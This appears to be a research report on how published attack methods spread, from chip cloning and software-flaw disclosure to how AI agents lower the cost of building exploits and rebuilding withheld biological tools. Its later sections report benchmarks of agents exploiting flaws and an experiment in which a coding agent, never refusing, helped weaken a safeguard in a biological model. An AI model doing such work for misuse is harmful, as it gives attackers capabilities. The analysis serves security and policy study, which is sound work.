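For attacks that depend on chance, such as guessing a password, GlobalPlatform's score uses the time needed for a 50% chance of success, so half of all attackers would need longer.

Attackers who use a published method still risk being caught, since defenders can read the publication too. The Dutch ticket system used central computers to look for suspicious transactions, and it could block cards. Royal Holloway confirmed the usual response time in interviews but noted that the system was handling only a few incidents. Nobody knew how it would perform if cloned cards became common.

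Ticket inspectors were another safeguard. TNO had stated publicly that a cloned card would look different from a real one, because it assumed a clone would be a card-sized circuit board. Royal Holloway disagreed because it considered some of the genuine designs fairly easy to reproduce and expected suitable blank chips to reach the market. It recommended a common security mark, such as a hologram.

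A faster attack is not necessarily easier to hide. In Nohl's comparison, the 30-second method was hard to detect, but one that took a minute on a PC was not. Attack potential scores take some account of detection but leave out punishment, so two attackers with the same tool and access would get the same score even if one had much more to lose.

### Skill that instructions leave out

A person may know how to do something without being able to explain it fully. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this *tacit knowledge*. A cyclist, for example, cannot teach balance by writing it down.

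In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins interviewed scientists who were trying to copy a new type of gas laser. He found none who had built a working one from published papers alone. Those who succeeded had been in contact with someone who already had a working laser, and even that did not guarantee success. The papers could leave out important details even when nobody was hiding them, because the scientists who wrote them did not always know which details mattered.

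Collins studied scientists trying to build equipment, not criminals trying to copy an attack, so his findings apply best to attacks that depend on delicate physical work. They apply much less to software, because a copied program runs the same way for a beginner as for its author. Tacit skill matters again when the program fails and the user has to work out why.

Some tacit knowledge also gets written down. Nohl and colleagues describe a problem in chip preparation that could ruin their images, and explain two ways they dealt with it. Radboud University's web page on its research, *Security Flaw in Mifare Classic*, refers readers to a master's thesis that explains how its author programmed the radio device. Conference papers often omit such detail for lack of space, so a follower who also finds the thesis has less to work out alone.

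### When a known technique stays hard to use

An attack technique can be public for years without being within everyone's reach, as the photographic method used on the MIFARE chip shows. Nohl and colleagues point out that reverse-engineering hardware was not new, and that companies, governments and armed forces did it frequently. But specialists charged high prices, and most people thought the method too expensive for ordinary attackers. The MIFARE cipher stayed out of public view for 14 years, while the manufacturer shipped more than a billion units.

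The test has two weaknesses. First, only the general idea was public. Nohl and colleagues describe theirs as the first published account of how to recover a cipher from a chip in this way. Second, someone may have recovered the cipher earlier in secret. Royal Holloway mentioned long-standing stories of unlicensed cards that used the same cipher, and thought it very likely that somebody had reconstructed it before the 2007 announcement. The cipher may therefore have been unsafe for part of the 14 years it went unpublished.

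The work was also easier than its high price suggested. *Secret Algorithms in Hardware* (Nohl, 2008) shows that the team could remove the chip's layers with sandpaper and photograph them through a simple optical microscope. Much of the remaining barrier was that other people had no cheap procedure to follow, and the team's paper supplied one.

Ion-beam machines, which can alter the circuits inside a chip, are a stronger counterexample to the idea that anyone can use a published method. ENISA requires operating an advanced one to be rated as expert work, even if the attack is well established, well described and not complex. Using such a machine efficiently takes very long experience, so an attacker without it has to hire an operator along with the equipment. The rating is based on the judgement of industry experts, not on a count of failed attempts. To remove this barrier, somebody would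 have to make the machine easier to operate or find a method that does not need it, as Nohl's team did with sandpaper and a microscope.

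## How soon and how often are published attacks reused?

A published method makes an attack easier to reuse, but attackers may still ignore it. The best record of what they do is for ordinary software, because antivirus products and network sensors log many attacks. Most publicly known software flaws also have a dated entry in a catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). An *exploit* is a program or technique that takes advantage of a flaw. A *zero-day* attack uses a flaw that is not yet public.

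### Attacks before and after disclosure

In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) measured how attacks on software flaws changed once the flaws became public. Their data came from their employer, Symantec, whose antivirus software recorded the program files downloaded on 11 million Windows computers between 2008 and 2012. For each known flaw, they identified malicious files that exploited it and searched the download records for the earliest copy. They counted a zero-day attack if a copy appeared before the flaw was disclosed.

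Bilge and Dumitras found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure. They were usually limited in scale, and 15 of the 18 flaws affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers studied. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000. The number of different malicious files also rose steeply, which Bilge and Dumitras attribute mainly to other criminals building proven exploits into their own malware.

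Attack potential decay predicts an increase after disclosure, but the size of the increase is less certain. The count covers downloads of malicious files before disclosure and antivirus detections afterward, and the two come from separate sets of records. That switch could easily produce a doubling, but not a 100,000-fold increase.

Each of the 18 flaws already had a working exploit and at least one attacker who thought it worth using, so other attackers were more likely to exploit them than most published flaws. The increase therefore doesn't apply to the average published flaw.

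Attacks persisted after they had spread. When Bilge and Dumitras wrote their paper, 58% of the relevant Symantec antivirus signatures were still detecting attacks. They concluded that four years of data was too little to calculate a half-life for the use of these flaws.

### Does the manner of disclosure matter?

Someone who finds a flaw can tell everyone at once (full disclosure) or tell the developer and security companies first (limited disclosure). *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compares the attacks that followed each. Their summary for the LSE Business Review describes the data as 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. The alerts are old, since *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* (Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, 2008) dates a log of the same size to 2006 and 2007.

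Under full disclosure, attacks started sooner, spread faster and reached more of the firms, but they also ended sooner, and the total number was about the same. Mitra and Ransbotham infer that defenders had responded sooner too, since attackers abandon a method when it stops working. Their earlier analysis, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (2013), found slightly fewer attacks in total.

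Mitra and Ransbotham found that full disclosure changed when attacks happened more than how many there were. This need not contradict the large increases that Bilge and Dumitras found, because Bilge and Dumitras compared a secret flaw with a public one. Mitra and Ransbotham compared two ways of making a flaw public, and attackers eventually learn about the flaw either way.

The effect was stronger when researchers reported many flaws at once. Mitra and Ransbotham suggest that attackers may deliberately strike when defenders are busy. However, nobody assigned flaws to one kind of disclosure at random, so the two groups of flaws may have differed in other ways.

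Kenna Security, a company that helped firms decide which flaws to fix first, compared how attacks and fixes spread across several hundred organisations. *Prioritization to Prediction v7* reports that defenders were ahead most of the time if the fix came out before the exploit code, but that most of this advantage disappeared if the code came out first. The data are several years old, and the previous volume in the series followed flaws published in 2019 until mid-2020.

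The security company Duo reported a 47-day advantage for attackers when exploit code was published first. But Jay Jacobs, whose firm Cyentia analysed the data, warned against concluding that the code had caused the attacks. Published code also shows defenders what an attack looks like, so they may have started to notice attacks that were already under way.

### How many published flaws do attackers use?

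Most flaws never get public exploit code. Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020), in *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, searched two common collections of exploits for code matching 75,807 flaws. Over six years, they found it for 3,164, or about 4%. When code did appear, the median delay after publication was two days, but the mean was 91 days because a minority of exploits came out much later.

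Public code does not always lead to an attack, and it leads to large-scale attacks even less often. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) cites earlier research that found attacks on only about 100 of the 50,000 flaws in vulnerability databases, or 0.2%. That research relied mainly on attacks against ordinary users' computers, so it would have missed many attacks aimed at particular organisations.

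More recent counts are higher but still small. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, added 884 to its list in 2025, a year in which the CVE catalogue grew by roughly 48,000 entries. Some of the 884 were older flaws, but even if all had been new, they would have made up less than 2% of the year's new entries.

These percentages depend on what counts as use. A single targeted break-in can put a flaw on VulnCheck's list, whereas the figure of 100 flaws includes only those attacked often enough for Symantec to detect it on customers' machines. The difference between 0.2% and 2% therefore does not show that exploitation has become ten times as common.

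### Attackers who avoid new work

Allodi and colleagues argue that criminals leave many known flaws alone because an attacker with a working exploit has little reason to acquire another. Their model of this "work-averse" attacker covers mass attackers, who want to infect many computers and do not care whose.

Suppose an attacker earns €900 a day from an old exploit and could earn €950 by adding a new one. If the new exploit costs €20,000 to develop, the extra €50 a day would take 400 days to cover that cost. If someone publishes a tool that the attacker can adapt for €500, the extra income would cover that cost in 10 days. These invented figures ignore the gradual loss of targets as owners install fixes.

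The model includes that loss. If *N* computers exist and an exploit works on a fraction *θ* of them, the number still vulnerable after time *t* is:

**N × θ × e^(−λt)**

Here *λ* is the rate at which owners install fixes. The attacker's income falls with this number until a new exploit becomes worth its cost. Allodi and colleagues calculate the best time to switch, *T*, as:

**T = (1/δ) × ln[C/r − (δ/(λ + δ)) × M]**

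*C* is the cost of developing the new exploit, *r* is the income from each vulnerable computer, and *M* is the number of additional computers that the new exploit can reach. The discount rate *δ* measures how strongly the attacker prefers money now to money later. A higher development cost makes the attacker wait longer, while more new targets shorten the wait. If two flaws affect the same version of a program, the second adds no new targets, so *M* is zero and the attacker has little reason to exploit both.

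The formula applies only if development is expensive compared with the income from the new targets. As the development cost *C* approaches zero, an attacker could add the exploit at any time, even for a small gain. A published tool can therefore matter much more than a published description, because it removes most of *C*.

To test the model, Allodi and colleagues used up to three years of Symantec records from each of more than a million computers. They checked whether pairs of attacks on the same or similar machines used the same flaw. In every category of software, the most common pair was two attacks on the same flaw. When two attacks were 1,000 days apart, both still used the same exploit in about 20% of cases. An earlier version of the work, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), found that an exploit lasted two years before a new one replaced it.

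The main exception supports the argument. Attackers used two different flaws in the same version of Internet Explorer, which they should avoid doing according to the model. But the public exploit code for the two flaws was almost identical, with some parts rearranged and variables renamed, so the second exploit took almost no work to make.

Attackers keep using old exploits for longer than a steady rate of patching would suggest. Allodi and colleagues cite a study in which owners took more than six months to fix 90% of vulnerable systems. If owners kept fixing 90% of the remaining systems every 180 days, only about one in 360,000 of the original systems would still be vulnerable after 1,000 days. Either some owners never install the fix, or attackers keep trying old exploits on machines where they no longer work. The Symantec data don't show which, because they include failed attacks as well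 as successful ones.

The model accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines were attacked, and the data do not identify individual attackers. Allodi and colleagues consider another explanation, that only a few people have the skill to write exploits and they lack the time to write more. They think this is less likely because many sellers compete on criminal markets. The model also does not describe every kind of crime. For instance, criminals who attack chip-and-PIN payment cards have few methods and update them quickly.

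### How the time to exploitation can be negative

Security companies often report how long attackers take to exploit a flaw after it becomes public. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, put the average at 63 days for 2018 and 2019, five days for 2023, and about minus seven days for 2025. The negative figure means that attacks began, on average, before the developer released a fix.

VulnCheck measures how soon a flaw is exploited by counting the days from the flaw's publication to its addition to VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws. The count is zero or negative if VulnCheck has evidence of an attack by the publication date. According to the company's annual reports, this was true of 23.6% of the exploited flaws added to the list in 2024 and about 29% in 2025.

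Four cases from 2026 show how an average can fall below zero:

| Flaw | First recorded activity by attackers | Days |
|---|---|---|
| cPanel, web-hosting software (April) | 17 days before disclosure | −17 |
| PHP2Shell, in the PHP programming language (October) | 4 days before the fix | −4 |
| PolyShell, in Magento online shops (March) | Within hours of disclosure | 0 |
| wp2shell, in WordPress websites (July) | Immediately after disclosure | 0 |

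On average, the first recorded attack came about five days before disclosure, although in two of the four cases nobody recorded an attack before disclosure. The cPanel date comes from MacDonald's *Field Notes* (2026), which describes 17 days of quiet probing before the developer announced the flaw. MacDonald's *Magento PolyShell* (2026) covers the March case. For WordPress, Elastic's *wp2shell hits WordPress* (2026) reports that demonstration tools appeared online within hours and that scanning for vulnerable sites immediately followed.

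These averages mix two kinds of attacker. Those who attack before publication must have found the flaw themselves, bought the method or learned of it through a leak. Followers rely on the publication, so their time from publication to attack can't be negative. If the average falls from five days to minus seven, this may be because more attackers are acting before publication rather than because followers have become faster. To measure attack potential decay, researchers would need the time from publication to the first follower's attack, which is harder to observe.

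The measured time to exploitation also depends on the starting date. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that some developers delay the CVE entry to give customers more time to update. Suppose a developer releases a fix on Monday, an attacker uses it to find and exploit the flaw on Thursday, and the CVE entry appears the following Monday. The time to exploitation is three days when measured from the fix and minus four days when measured from the CVE entry.

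Attackers may also speed up because they expect publication. Bilge and Dumitras describe a 2011 exploit that somebody sent to 15 organisations in the two weeks before disclosure, apparently to use it as much as possible while it still worked.

Most flaws have no recorded attack. All these figures leave out unexploited flaws, because they have no time to exploitation. An average of five days therefore applies only to flaws that were exploited, not to every newly published flaw.

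Exploitation can also look faster in recent years than it is. Suppose that attackers exploit half of a group of flaws one month after publication and the other half after 25 months. The true average is 13 months, but a study that ends after a year will include only the early half, giving an average of one month. VulnCheck avoids this problem by grouping flaws by the year in which it lists them, so a flaw from 2019 can still appear in the figures for 2026. But VulnCheck may list a flaw later than its first attack, which makes some of the measured times too long.

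No single instrument detects every attack. A team including Patrick McDaniel of the University of Wisconsin–Madison reconstructed timelines for 63 threats from two years of internet scanning traffic. That method works for attacks that arrive over the network, but not for a malicious document sent to one person.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP is the programming language behind about 70% of websites. In October 2026, news of two critical flaws in it leaked before a fix was ready. The flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run programs on a web server without logging in. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October. According to reports collected in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026), some website operators took their sites offline while they waited for the fixes or installed them.

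The first attempts came before the fixes. Tsai quotes Amazon's finding that its decoy servers, set up to attract and record attacks, had logged an attempt on 17 October. *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), by the security company OffSeq, reports that the company's own decoys received their first suspicious request about 16 hours before the fix. OffSeq saw attempts from nine internet addresses in its first 48 hours of observation. Its decoys recorded requests but could not be broken into, so they could not show whether the attacks would have worked.

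By 26 October, another network of sensors had recorded more than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Of these addresses, 171 had gone beyond probing and were sending code to run on the server. The busiest hour so far had been that same morning. (The two networks differ, so the rise from nine addresses to 600 does not measure how fast the attacks spread.)

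Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 successful break-ins on decoy servers that he had deliberately left without the fix. He had also chosen a configuration that made the attack easier, so his results proved that the attack could work but not that it would work on most websites.

There was still no confirmed public report of a break-in at a real organisation, and no sign of mass exploitation. Unit 42 had linked PHP2Shell to an attack on a European government agency, but withdrew the statement on 25 October because it could not confirm how the attackers got in. SC Media UK points out that a successful attack might have gone unreported.

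One reason may be that later attackers lacked a reliable tool. The security company Trail of Bits had written an exploit that its chief executive said worked on standard configurations, but had not released it. Other attackers knew about the flaws and could study the fixes, but still had to make an attack work on servers with different settings. The rapid fixes and temporary shutdowns also removed targets. The public evidence does not show whether the lack of a tool or the loss of targets mattered more.

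Six weeks later, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether PHP2Shell was a real emergency or the alarm was an overreaction. The lack of a known disaster is not enough to settle this, since the emergency response may have prevented one. But 50,000 requests are weak evidence of danger if nearly all of them would have failed.

### The Kia and Hyundai thefts

Car thefts in the United States show what can happen when imitators have a complete method and millions of similar targets. Many Kia and Hyundai cars lacked an electronic immobiliser, which stops the engine from starting without the right key, so thieves could start them without specialised equipment. The Highway Loss Data Institute, a research organisation funded by insurers, found that immobilisers were standard on 96% of other manufacturers' 2015 models but only 26% of Kia and Hyundai models.

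Thefts first surged around Milwaukee, Wisconsin, during the pandemic. Videos on TikTok and other social media then helped spread the method across the country, especially from the summer of 2022. In the first half of 2023, the institute recorded more than ten times as many theft claims per insured Kia or Hyundai as in the first half of 2020.

The cars had been vulnerable since they left the factory, but more people now knew the method and wanted to use it. The videos may also have made the thefts fashionable among teenagers, so the increase may reflect publicity and imitation as well as the lower skill required. Claims data can't separate these causes. They also leave out cars without theft insurance, and older and cheaper cars are less likely to have it.

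In February 2023, the manufacturers began offering free software that stops a locked car from starting without its key. The institute later found that cars with the update had 64% fewer claims for theft of the whole vehicle than similar cars without it. Drivers had to lock the car with the remote key to activate the protection. Claims for vandalism were higher among updated cars, probably because some thieves broke in before finding that the method no longer worked.

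Getting the software usually required a visit to a dealer, so many cars remained unprotected. If three in ten cars have the update and it prevents 64% of thefts of those cars, thefts overall fall by only 19%. The reduction would be even smaller if thieves moved on to cars without the update, which this calculation assumes they don't.

### Why some attacks spread and most do not

Attackers concentrate on a few published flaws, so reuse can be fast and widespread even though most flaws are rarely exploited. Bilge and Dumitras studied flaws that attackers were already exploiting, while Householder and colleagues started with every flaw in the catalogue. Attacks on the first group can therefore increase thousands of times while almost no attacks target the rest.

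Allodi and colleagues report little correlation between a flaw's standard severity score and attacks on ordinary users. A severe flaw can be hard to exploit reliably, or affect a program that few people use. Attackers may also ignore it because an older exploit already works on the same computers.

How ready a method is to use better explains how soon it is reused. A car thief could copy a short video, but someone who had read about PHP2Shell still needed expert work to build a reliable attack. In the WordPress case, tools were online within hours and scanning began immediately. A layman who read the October 2008 paper on the MIFARE card still could not attack it without further help.

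A ready-made attack method is more valuable when its targets are alike. Thieves could use the same technique on millions of cars, but PHP servers differed enough that an attack that worked on one might fail on another. The FIDO Alliance's replicability factor was designed for phones, but it captures this difference.

Attackers also need a published attack to let them do something they can't already do. A new exploit for a program version they can already attack may add no victims, but the car theft method gave an easy way to steal cars to teenagers who had no other. Defenders can reduce what later attackers gain by fixing most targets before those attackers are ready. They had much less time to do this for the cPanel flaw, which attackers exploited for 17 days before it was announced, than they have when a fix comes out before attacks begin.

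No study here tests all these conditions together, so they explain past cases better than they predict new ones. A flaw can also move from one group to the other long after publication. For example, if someone released a reliable PHP2Shell tool, every server without the fix would immediately become an easier target.

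## How does AI change the cost of finding and copying attacks?

Someone who has only a research paper or a security fix still has to build a working attack from it, and until recently that usually took an expert. AI agents, language models that can run programs and carry out long tasks on their own, can now do part of this work, so an attacker needs less expert help.

AI agents can also find attacks that nobody has published, which reduces the effort the first attacker needs. Keeping a method secret becomes more valuable if copying gets easier while finding stays hard, but less valuable if attackers can easily find the same method themselves.

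### Rebuilding a tool from a paper

Biological AI tools are models that help scientists predict or design proteins and other molecules. Because some of them could also help someone cause harm, developers may publish a paper about a tool but keep the tool itself private. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) recommends a tiered system of managed access, which makes misuse less likely and provides a basis for overseeing how people use the tool. Managed access only works if outsiders can't rebuild the tool from what its developers have published.

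Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBAIT*, tested whether AI agents can rebuild research tools. The tools are ordinary ones, but rebuilding them resembles a follower's task of turning a description into a working program. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the study jointly, and AISI announced it on 26 October 2026.

Four AI models each tried to rebuild three tools. Each model made three attempts at each tool with only the abstract of the original paper and three with the whole paper, for a total of 72 attempts. In each attempt, the agent had the training data, 12 hours on one graphics processor and no internet access.

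| Tool | Average score with the abstract only | Average score with the full paper | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-source tool for designing molecules | 100.9% | 99.8% | $13 |
| Well-known protein-design tool | 84.5% | 92.2% | $19 |
| Most complex tool | No clear success | No clear success | $31 |

Each score compares the rebuilt tool with the original on a single measure of quality. The agents could concentrate on that measure, so a score above 100% does not mean the copy is a better tool. All four agents came close to the maximum on the molecule-design task, which was too easy to show which agents were stronger.

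On the most complex tool, one model scored around 100% by looking up known structures instead of building a tool that could design new ones. The best genuine attempts reached about 60%, but their designs were much less varied than the original tool's. The time limit may explain part of this failure, since the original developers' training code scored zero when the researchers ran it for 12 hours.

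The agents may also have remembered some of the answers from training. An automated check found clear or possible signs of this in 24 of the 72 attempts, 17 of which involved the well-known protein-design tool, whose code is public. Remembering an answer helps an attacker as much as working it out when the target is well known, but it would not help with a tool that appeared after the model was trained.

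Withholding most of the paper made little difference. For the protein-design tool, an agent with only the abstract scored about eight points lower on average. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) warns that safeguards against misuse may fail if people can reconstruct a closed tool from limited public information. However, every agent in the study received the training data, so the results apply to withholding code and descriptions but don't show how much protection a developer gains by withholding data.

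### What is still worth withholding?

*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, an analysis by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black for the research organisation GovAI, includes a small experiment. Over a weekend in March 2026, Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used Anthropic's coding agent to repeat experts' published work on weakening a safeguard in an open-weight biological model. The expert behind the original work had needed several weeks. The agent never refused, and the experiment cost about $760.

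The comparison may overstate the agent's performance. Another team had since published useful training code, which the expert did not have. The saving therefore came partly from that code and partly from AI, and one experiment cannot separate the two effects. The new version of the model also showed no statistically significant improvement on unseen test data. Righetti and colleagues consider the actual risk low, because other public models already perform better on some of the tasks that matter for misuse.

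They conclude that developers should not rely on coding being difficult. Leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data is a weak safeguard by itself if others can obtain it and train the model on it. They recommend checking the identity of people who use the most powerful tools, restricting access to dangerous new datasets, and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

Their cost estimates show why data may be the better thing to protect. Training AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, probably cost about $1 million in 2021 and might cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. The protein data used to train it took decades of laboratory work and about $12 billion to produce. A coding agent can write the training program but cannot replace those measurements. Righetti and colleagues are less sure that data will always be the obstacle, since some harmful abilities may need little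 of it, and agents can gather public data scattered across many papers.

Testing a tool and an agent separately may also give misleading results. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, warns that the two together may have abilities that neither shows alone.

### Software flaws with and without a description

Researchers can measure how much a publication helps an AI agent by giving the agent the same task with and without the published information. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024) reported that an agent using the model GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 known software flaws (87%) when it had their descriptions, but only one (7%) without them. The nine other models in the test exploited none. In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues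 (2024) used one agent to plan the work and others to carry it out. This team improved on earlier agents by up to 4.3 times on flaws that the agents knew nothing about.

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 40 critical flaws in web applications. With up to five attempts per flaw, agents exploited up to 13% of the flaws without a description and up to 25% with one. An attempt cost $1.70 or less on average. Even if every flaw took five attempts at that price, a 25% success rate would mean about $34 per exploited flaw. The researchers themselves needed 5 to 24 hours for each flaw, including the time to set up the application.

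One of the agents did better without the descriptions. In at least one case, it ignored the flaw in the description and found an easier one in the same application. A description can therefore lead an attacker to a harder flaw than they would have found alone.

*CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao et al., 2026) tested what agents can learn from a security fix. The agents were given each program's versions from before and after the fix, but not its source code or any description of the flaw. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 found and triggered the flaw in 88 of 100 programs and produced a working exploit for 20. The last two rows of the table show how this agent performed on smaller sets of programs when given different amounts of information.

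| Test | Information added | Exploited without it | Exploited with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 agent, 15 flaws (2024) | Description | 7% | 87% |
| CVE-Bench, 40 flaws (2025) | Description | Up to 13% | Up to 25% |
| CyberBinGym, 50 programs (2026) | Description | 24% | 20% |
| CyberBinGym, 20 programs (2026) | Fixed version of the program | 10% | 25% |

The tests used different flaws as well as different models, so the table does not show a steady trend. In the 2026 comparison, the description probably added little because the agent already had the fixed program and could see what had changed. The drop from 24% to 20% is only two programs and could easily be chance.

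The fixed version helped more, raising the number of exploits from two to five out of 20 and lowering the average cost per program from $36.59 to $31.42. Counting failures, each working exploit cost about $366 without the fixed version and $126 with it. These figures are rough because they depend on so few successes, but they show the same trend as the 2008 work of Brumley and colleagues. That work needed purpose-built software, whereas the 2026 agents are general coding assistants.

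*Aftershock* (2026) examines a similar problem in Android phones. Android is based on Linux, and a fix may be public in Linux before it reaches Android users. The study concludes that developers pass on these fixes too slowly to keep up with automated exploit development. Still, the study's AI agents used up their budget on three flaws without producing a verified exploit, although people had already published exploits for all three.

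### Finding an attack that nobody has published

HAWK is a method for making digital signatures, which prove who created a message. It was designed to withstand quantum computers and was a candidate for a US standard. Experts had reviewed it for two years when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced a much faster attack in July.

One Anthropic researcher developed the attack on HAWK with the model Claude Mythos Preview, using about 60 hours and about $100,000 in model usage. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly managed the project while the model worked on the mathematics. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected work from about 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack, and nobody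 was using HAWK in a real product.

The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026), in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*, points out that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The model applied known tools more thoroughly than people had. It started with an extensive study of the published research, which had already proved that a certain kind of weakness would make an attack possible, but nobody had found such a weakness in HAWK. The amount of work the first attacker must do therefore also depends on publications, because even an attack that nobody has described may require little beyond a public result.

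The $100,000 can't be compared directly with the two years of expert review because no one has estimated what that review cost. The experts also had other work, and many of them were probably not looking for this particular weakness. $100,000 was enough in this case, but how much AI saved is unknown.

After Anthropic released demonstration code, others could repeat the attack at much lower cost. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that the attack on the smallest version took three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores, which would cost about $18 at an assumed price of five cents per core per hour. Someone using the same code against a larger version would still be unable to finish the calculation, even if the method had been cheap to discover.

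AI's ability to do such work is growing quickly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) measures the length of security task that a model can complete 80% of the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which is slightly less than a threefold increase in a year. By February 2026, its estimate was a doubling every 4.7 months, or almost a sixfold increase in a year.

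AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that models process. So when a model completes a longer task, the same amount of output replaces more expert work, although some models cost more per token than others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could handle tasks that take experts about 16 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded both trends and solved nearly all of the longest tasks, which take experts 8 to 12 hours, so the test could no longer measure their limit. The test has only six tasks of that length, and many of the human times are estimates. AISI warns that the results do not show how well the models would do against defended systems.

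Cheaper discovery can make rarely used products worth attacking. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) explains that the cost of developing an exploit hardly depends on how many people use the product, so attackers have concentrated on popular ones. In the earlier example, the attacker gained €500 per use and needed 200 uses to recover the €100,000 development cost. If AI reduced that cost to €1,000, two uses would be enough.

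### The ratio between the two costs

The effect of secrecy depends on how much more the first attacker pays than a follower:

**R = first attacker's cost ÷ follower's cost**

The first attacker's cost covers finding the attack and using it once, while the follower's covers turning the public information into a working attack and using it once. In the earlier example, the first attacker paid €100,500 and the follower paid €500, so *R* was 201.

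AI can lower both costs and still move the ratio in either direction. These figures are invented:

| Situation | First attacker | Follower | Ratio | Attackers whom secrecy stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | €100,000 | €10,000 | 10 | Budgets from €10,000 up to €100,000 |
| AI helps more with copying | €50,000 | €1,000 | 50 | Budgets from €1,000 up to €50,000 |
| AI helps equally with both | €10,000 | €1,000 | 10 | Budgets from €1,000 up to €10,000 |
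| AI helps more with finding | €10,000 | €5,000 | 2 | Budgets from €5,000 up to €10,000 |

Keeping an attack method secret only stops attackers who can afford to copy it but not to find it. Suppose a gang with €20,000 was in this position before AI. If AI mainly makes copying cheaper, the gang still needs someone else to publish the method, and many poorer attackers can now afford to copy it once it is published. Secrecy then matters more because it stops more attackers.

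If both costs fall by 90%, the ratio stays at 10, but the gang can now afford to find the attack on its own, and secrecy stops only attackers with less than €10,000. If the cost of finding falls faster than the cost of copying, secrecy stops only a narrow group of attackers, and defenders gain more by fixing the product quickly. To judge how much a secret protects, a defender needs to know the ratio, the first attacker's cost in money, and which attackers can pay it.

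The ratio between the cost of finding an attack and the cost of copying it varies widely. In the CyberBinGym test, the agent cost $366 without the fixed program and $126 with it, a ratio of about three if the agent without it is treated as a first attacker. For the smallest version of HAWK, finding the attack cost $100,000 and copying it is assumed to cost $18, a ratio above 5,000. Neither case includes the cost of the same work without AI, so they cannot show whether AI has raised or lowered the ratio.

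### What still costs time and money

The compute cost of an attempt can be misleading because many attempts fail. In the main CyberBinGym test, the GPT-5.6 agent cost $28 per program and the Claude Opus 5 agent cost $15. But GPT-5.6 succeeded on 20 programs and Claude on six, so a working exploit cost about $141 with GPT-5.6 and $248 with Claude.

Spending less on compute can also mean finding no exploits. Wijayadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 on 20 programs. Turning off its extended reasoning cut the cost from $31.42 to $2.33 per program, but the number of exploits fell from five to zero. AISI has likewise found that raising the spending limit increases the ability it measures. A test that finds no exploit may therefore have failed only because its budget was too small.

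Most of these programs also lacked common protections against attack. When the researchers rebuilt the 20 programs that GPT-5.6 had exploited and turned those protections on, the model could exploit only two. Some of the failures may have been due to bad luck or technical problems, but exploits for well-protected software probably cost much more than $141.

The $100,000 HAWK figure covers one successful search. If every search cost that much but only one in five found an attack, each success would cost $500,000 on average.

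A wrong answer from an AI model can look convincing, but this is a minor problem for ordinary software because the attacker can run the exploit and see whether it works. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) notes that this check usually takes little effort and gives a clear result, so an agent can keep trying until it succeeds. The HAWK attack was also easy to check because anyone could run the code.

Mythos Preview's other result in July was a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. This result was harder to check because the attack is far too large for anyone to run, so people had to check the reasoning. The model found the attack in about a week, but Anthropic needed two researchers for nearly a month to become confident it was correct. Green says checking is the new bottleneck for results of this kind. The bottleneck matters less to criminals, because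 they can't use an attack that nobody can run to steal anything.

An AI agent can write a program but cannot by itself do delicate physical work in a laboratory. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines a 2025 study in which AI models had not improved beginners' laboratory work. It found that the models had often given wrong advice, so the beginners' lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle. Newer models give more accurate advice.

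The 2025 result is therefore weak evidence that practical skill will remain a barrier. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further, arguing that biosecurity experts risk relying too much on attackers' inexperience. Attackers with better advice still need equipment and materials, so Righetti and colleagues want more checks on synthetic DNA orders.

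Safeguards may make an AI agent refuse to help with an attack, but tests differ on how often this happens. Wijayadi and colleagues used special-access programmes and turned the safeguards off, so their success rates reflect what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer would get. Claude Fable 5 refused to take part in the rebuilding study, while Lukosiute's agent completed its work without refusing.

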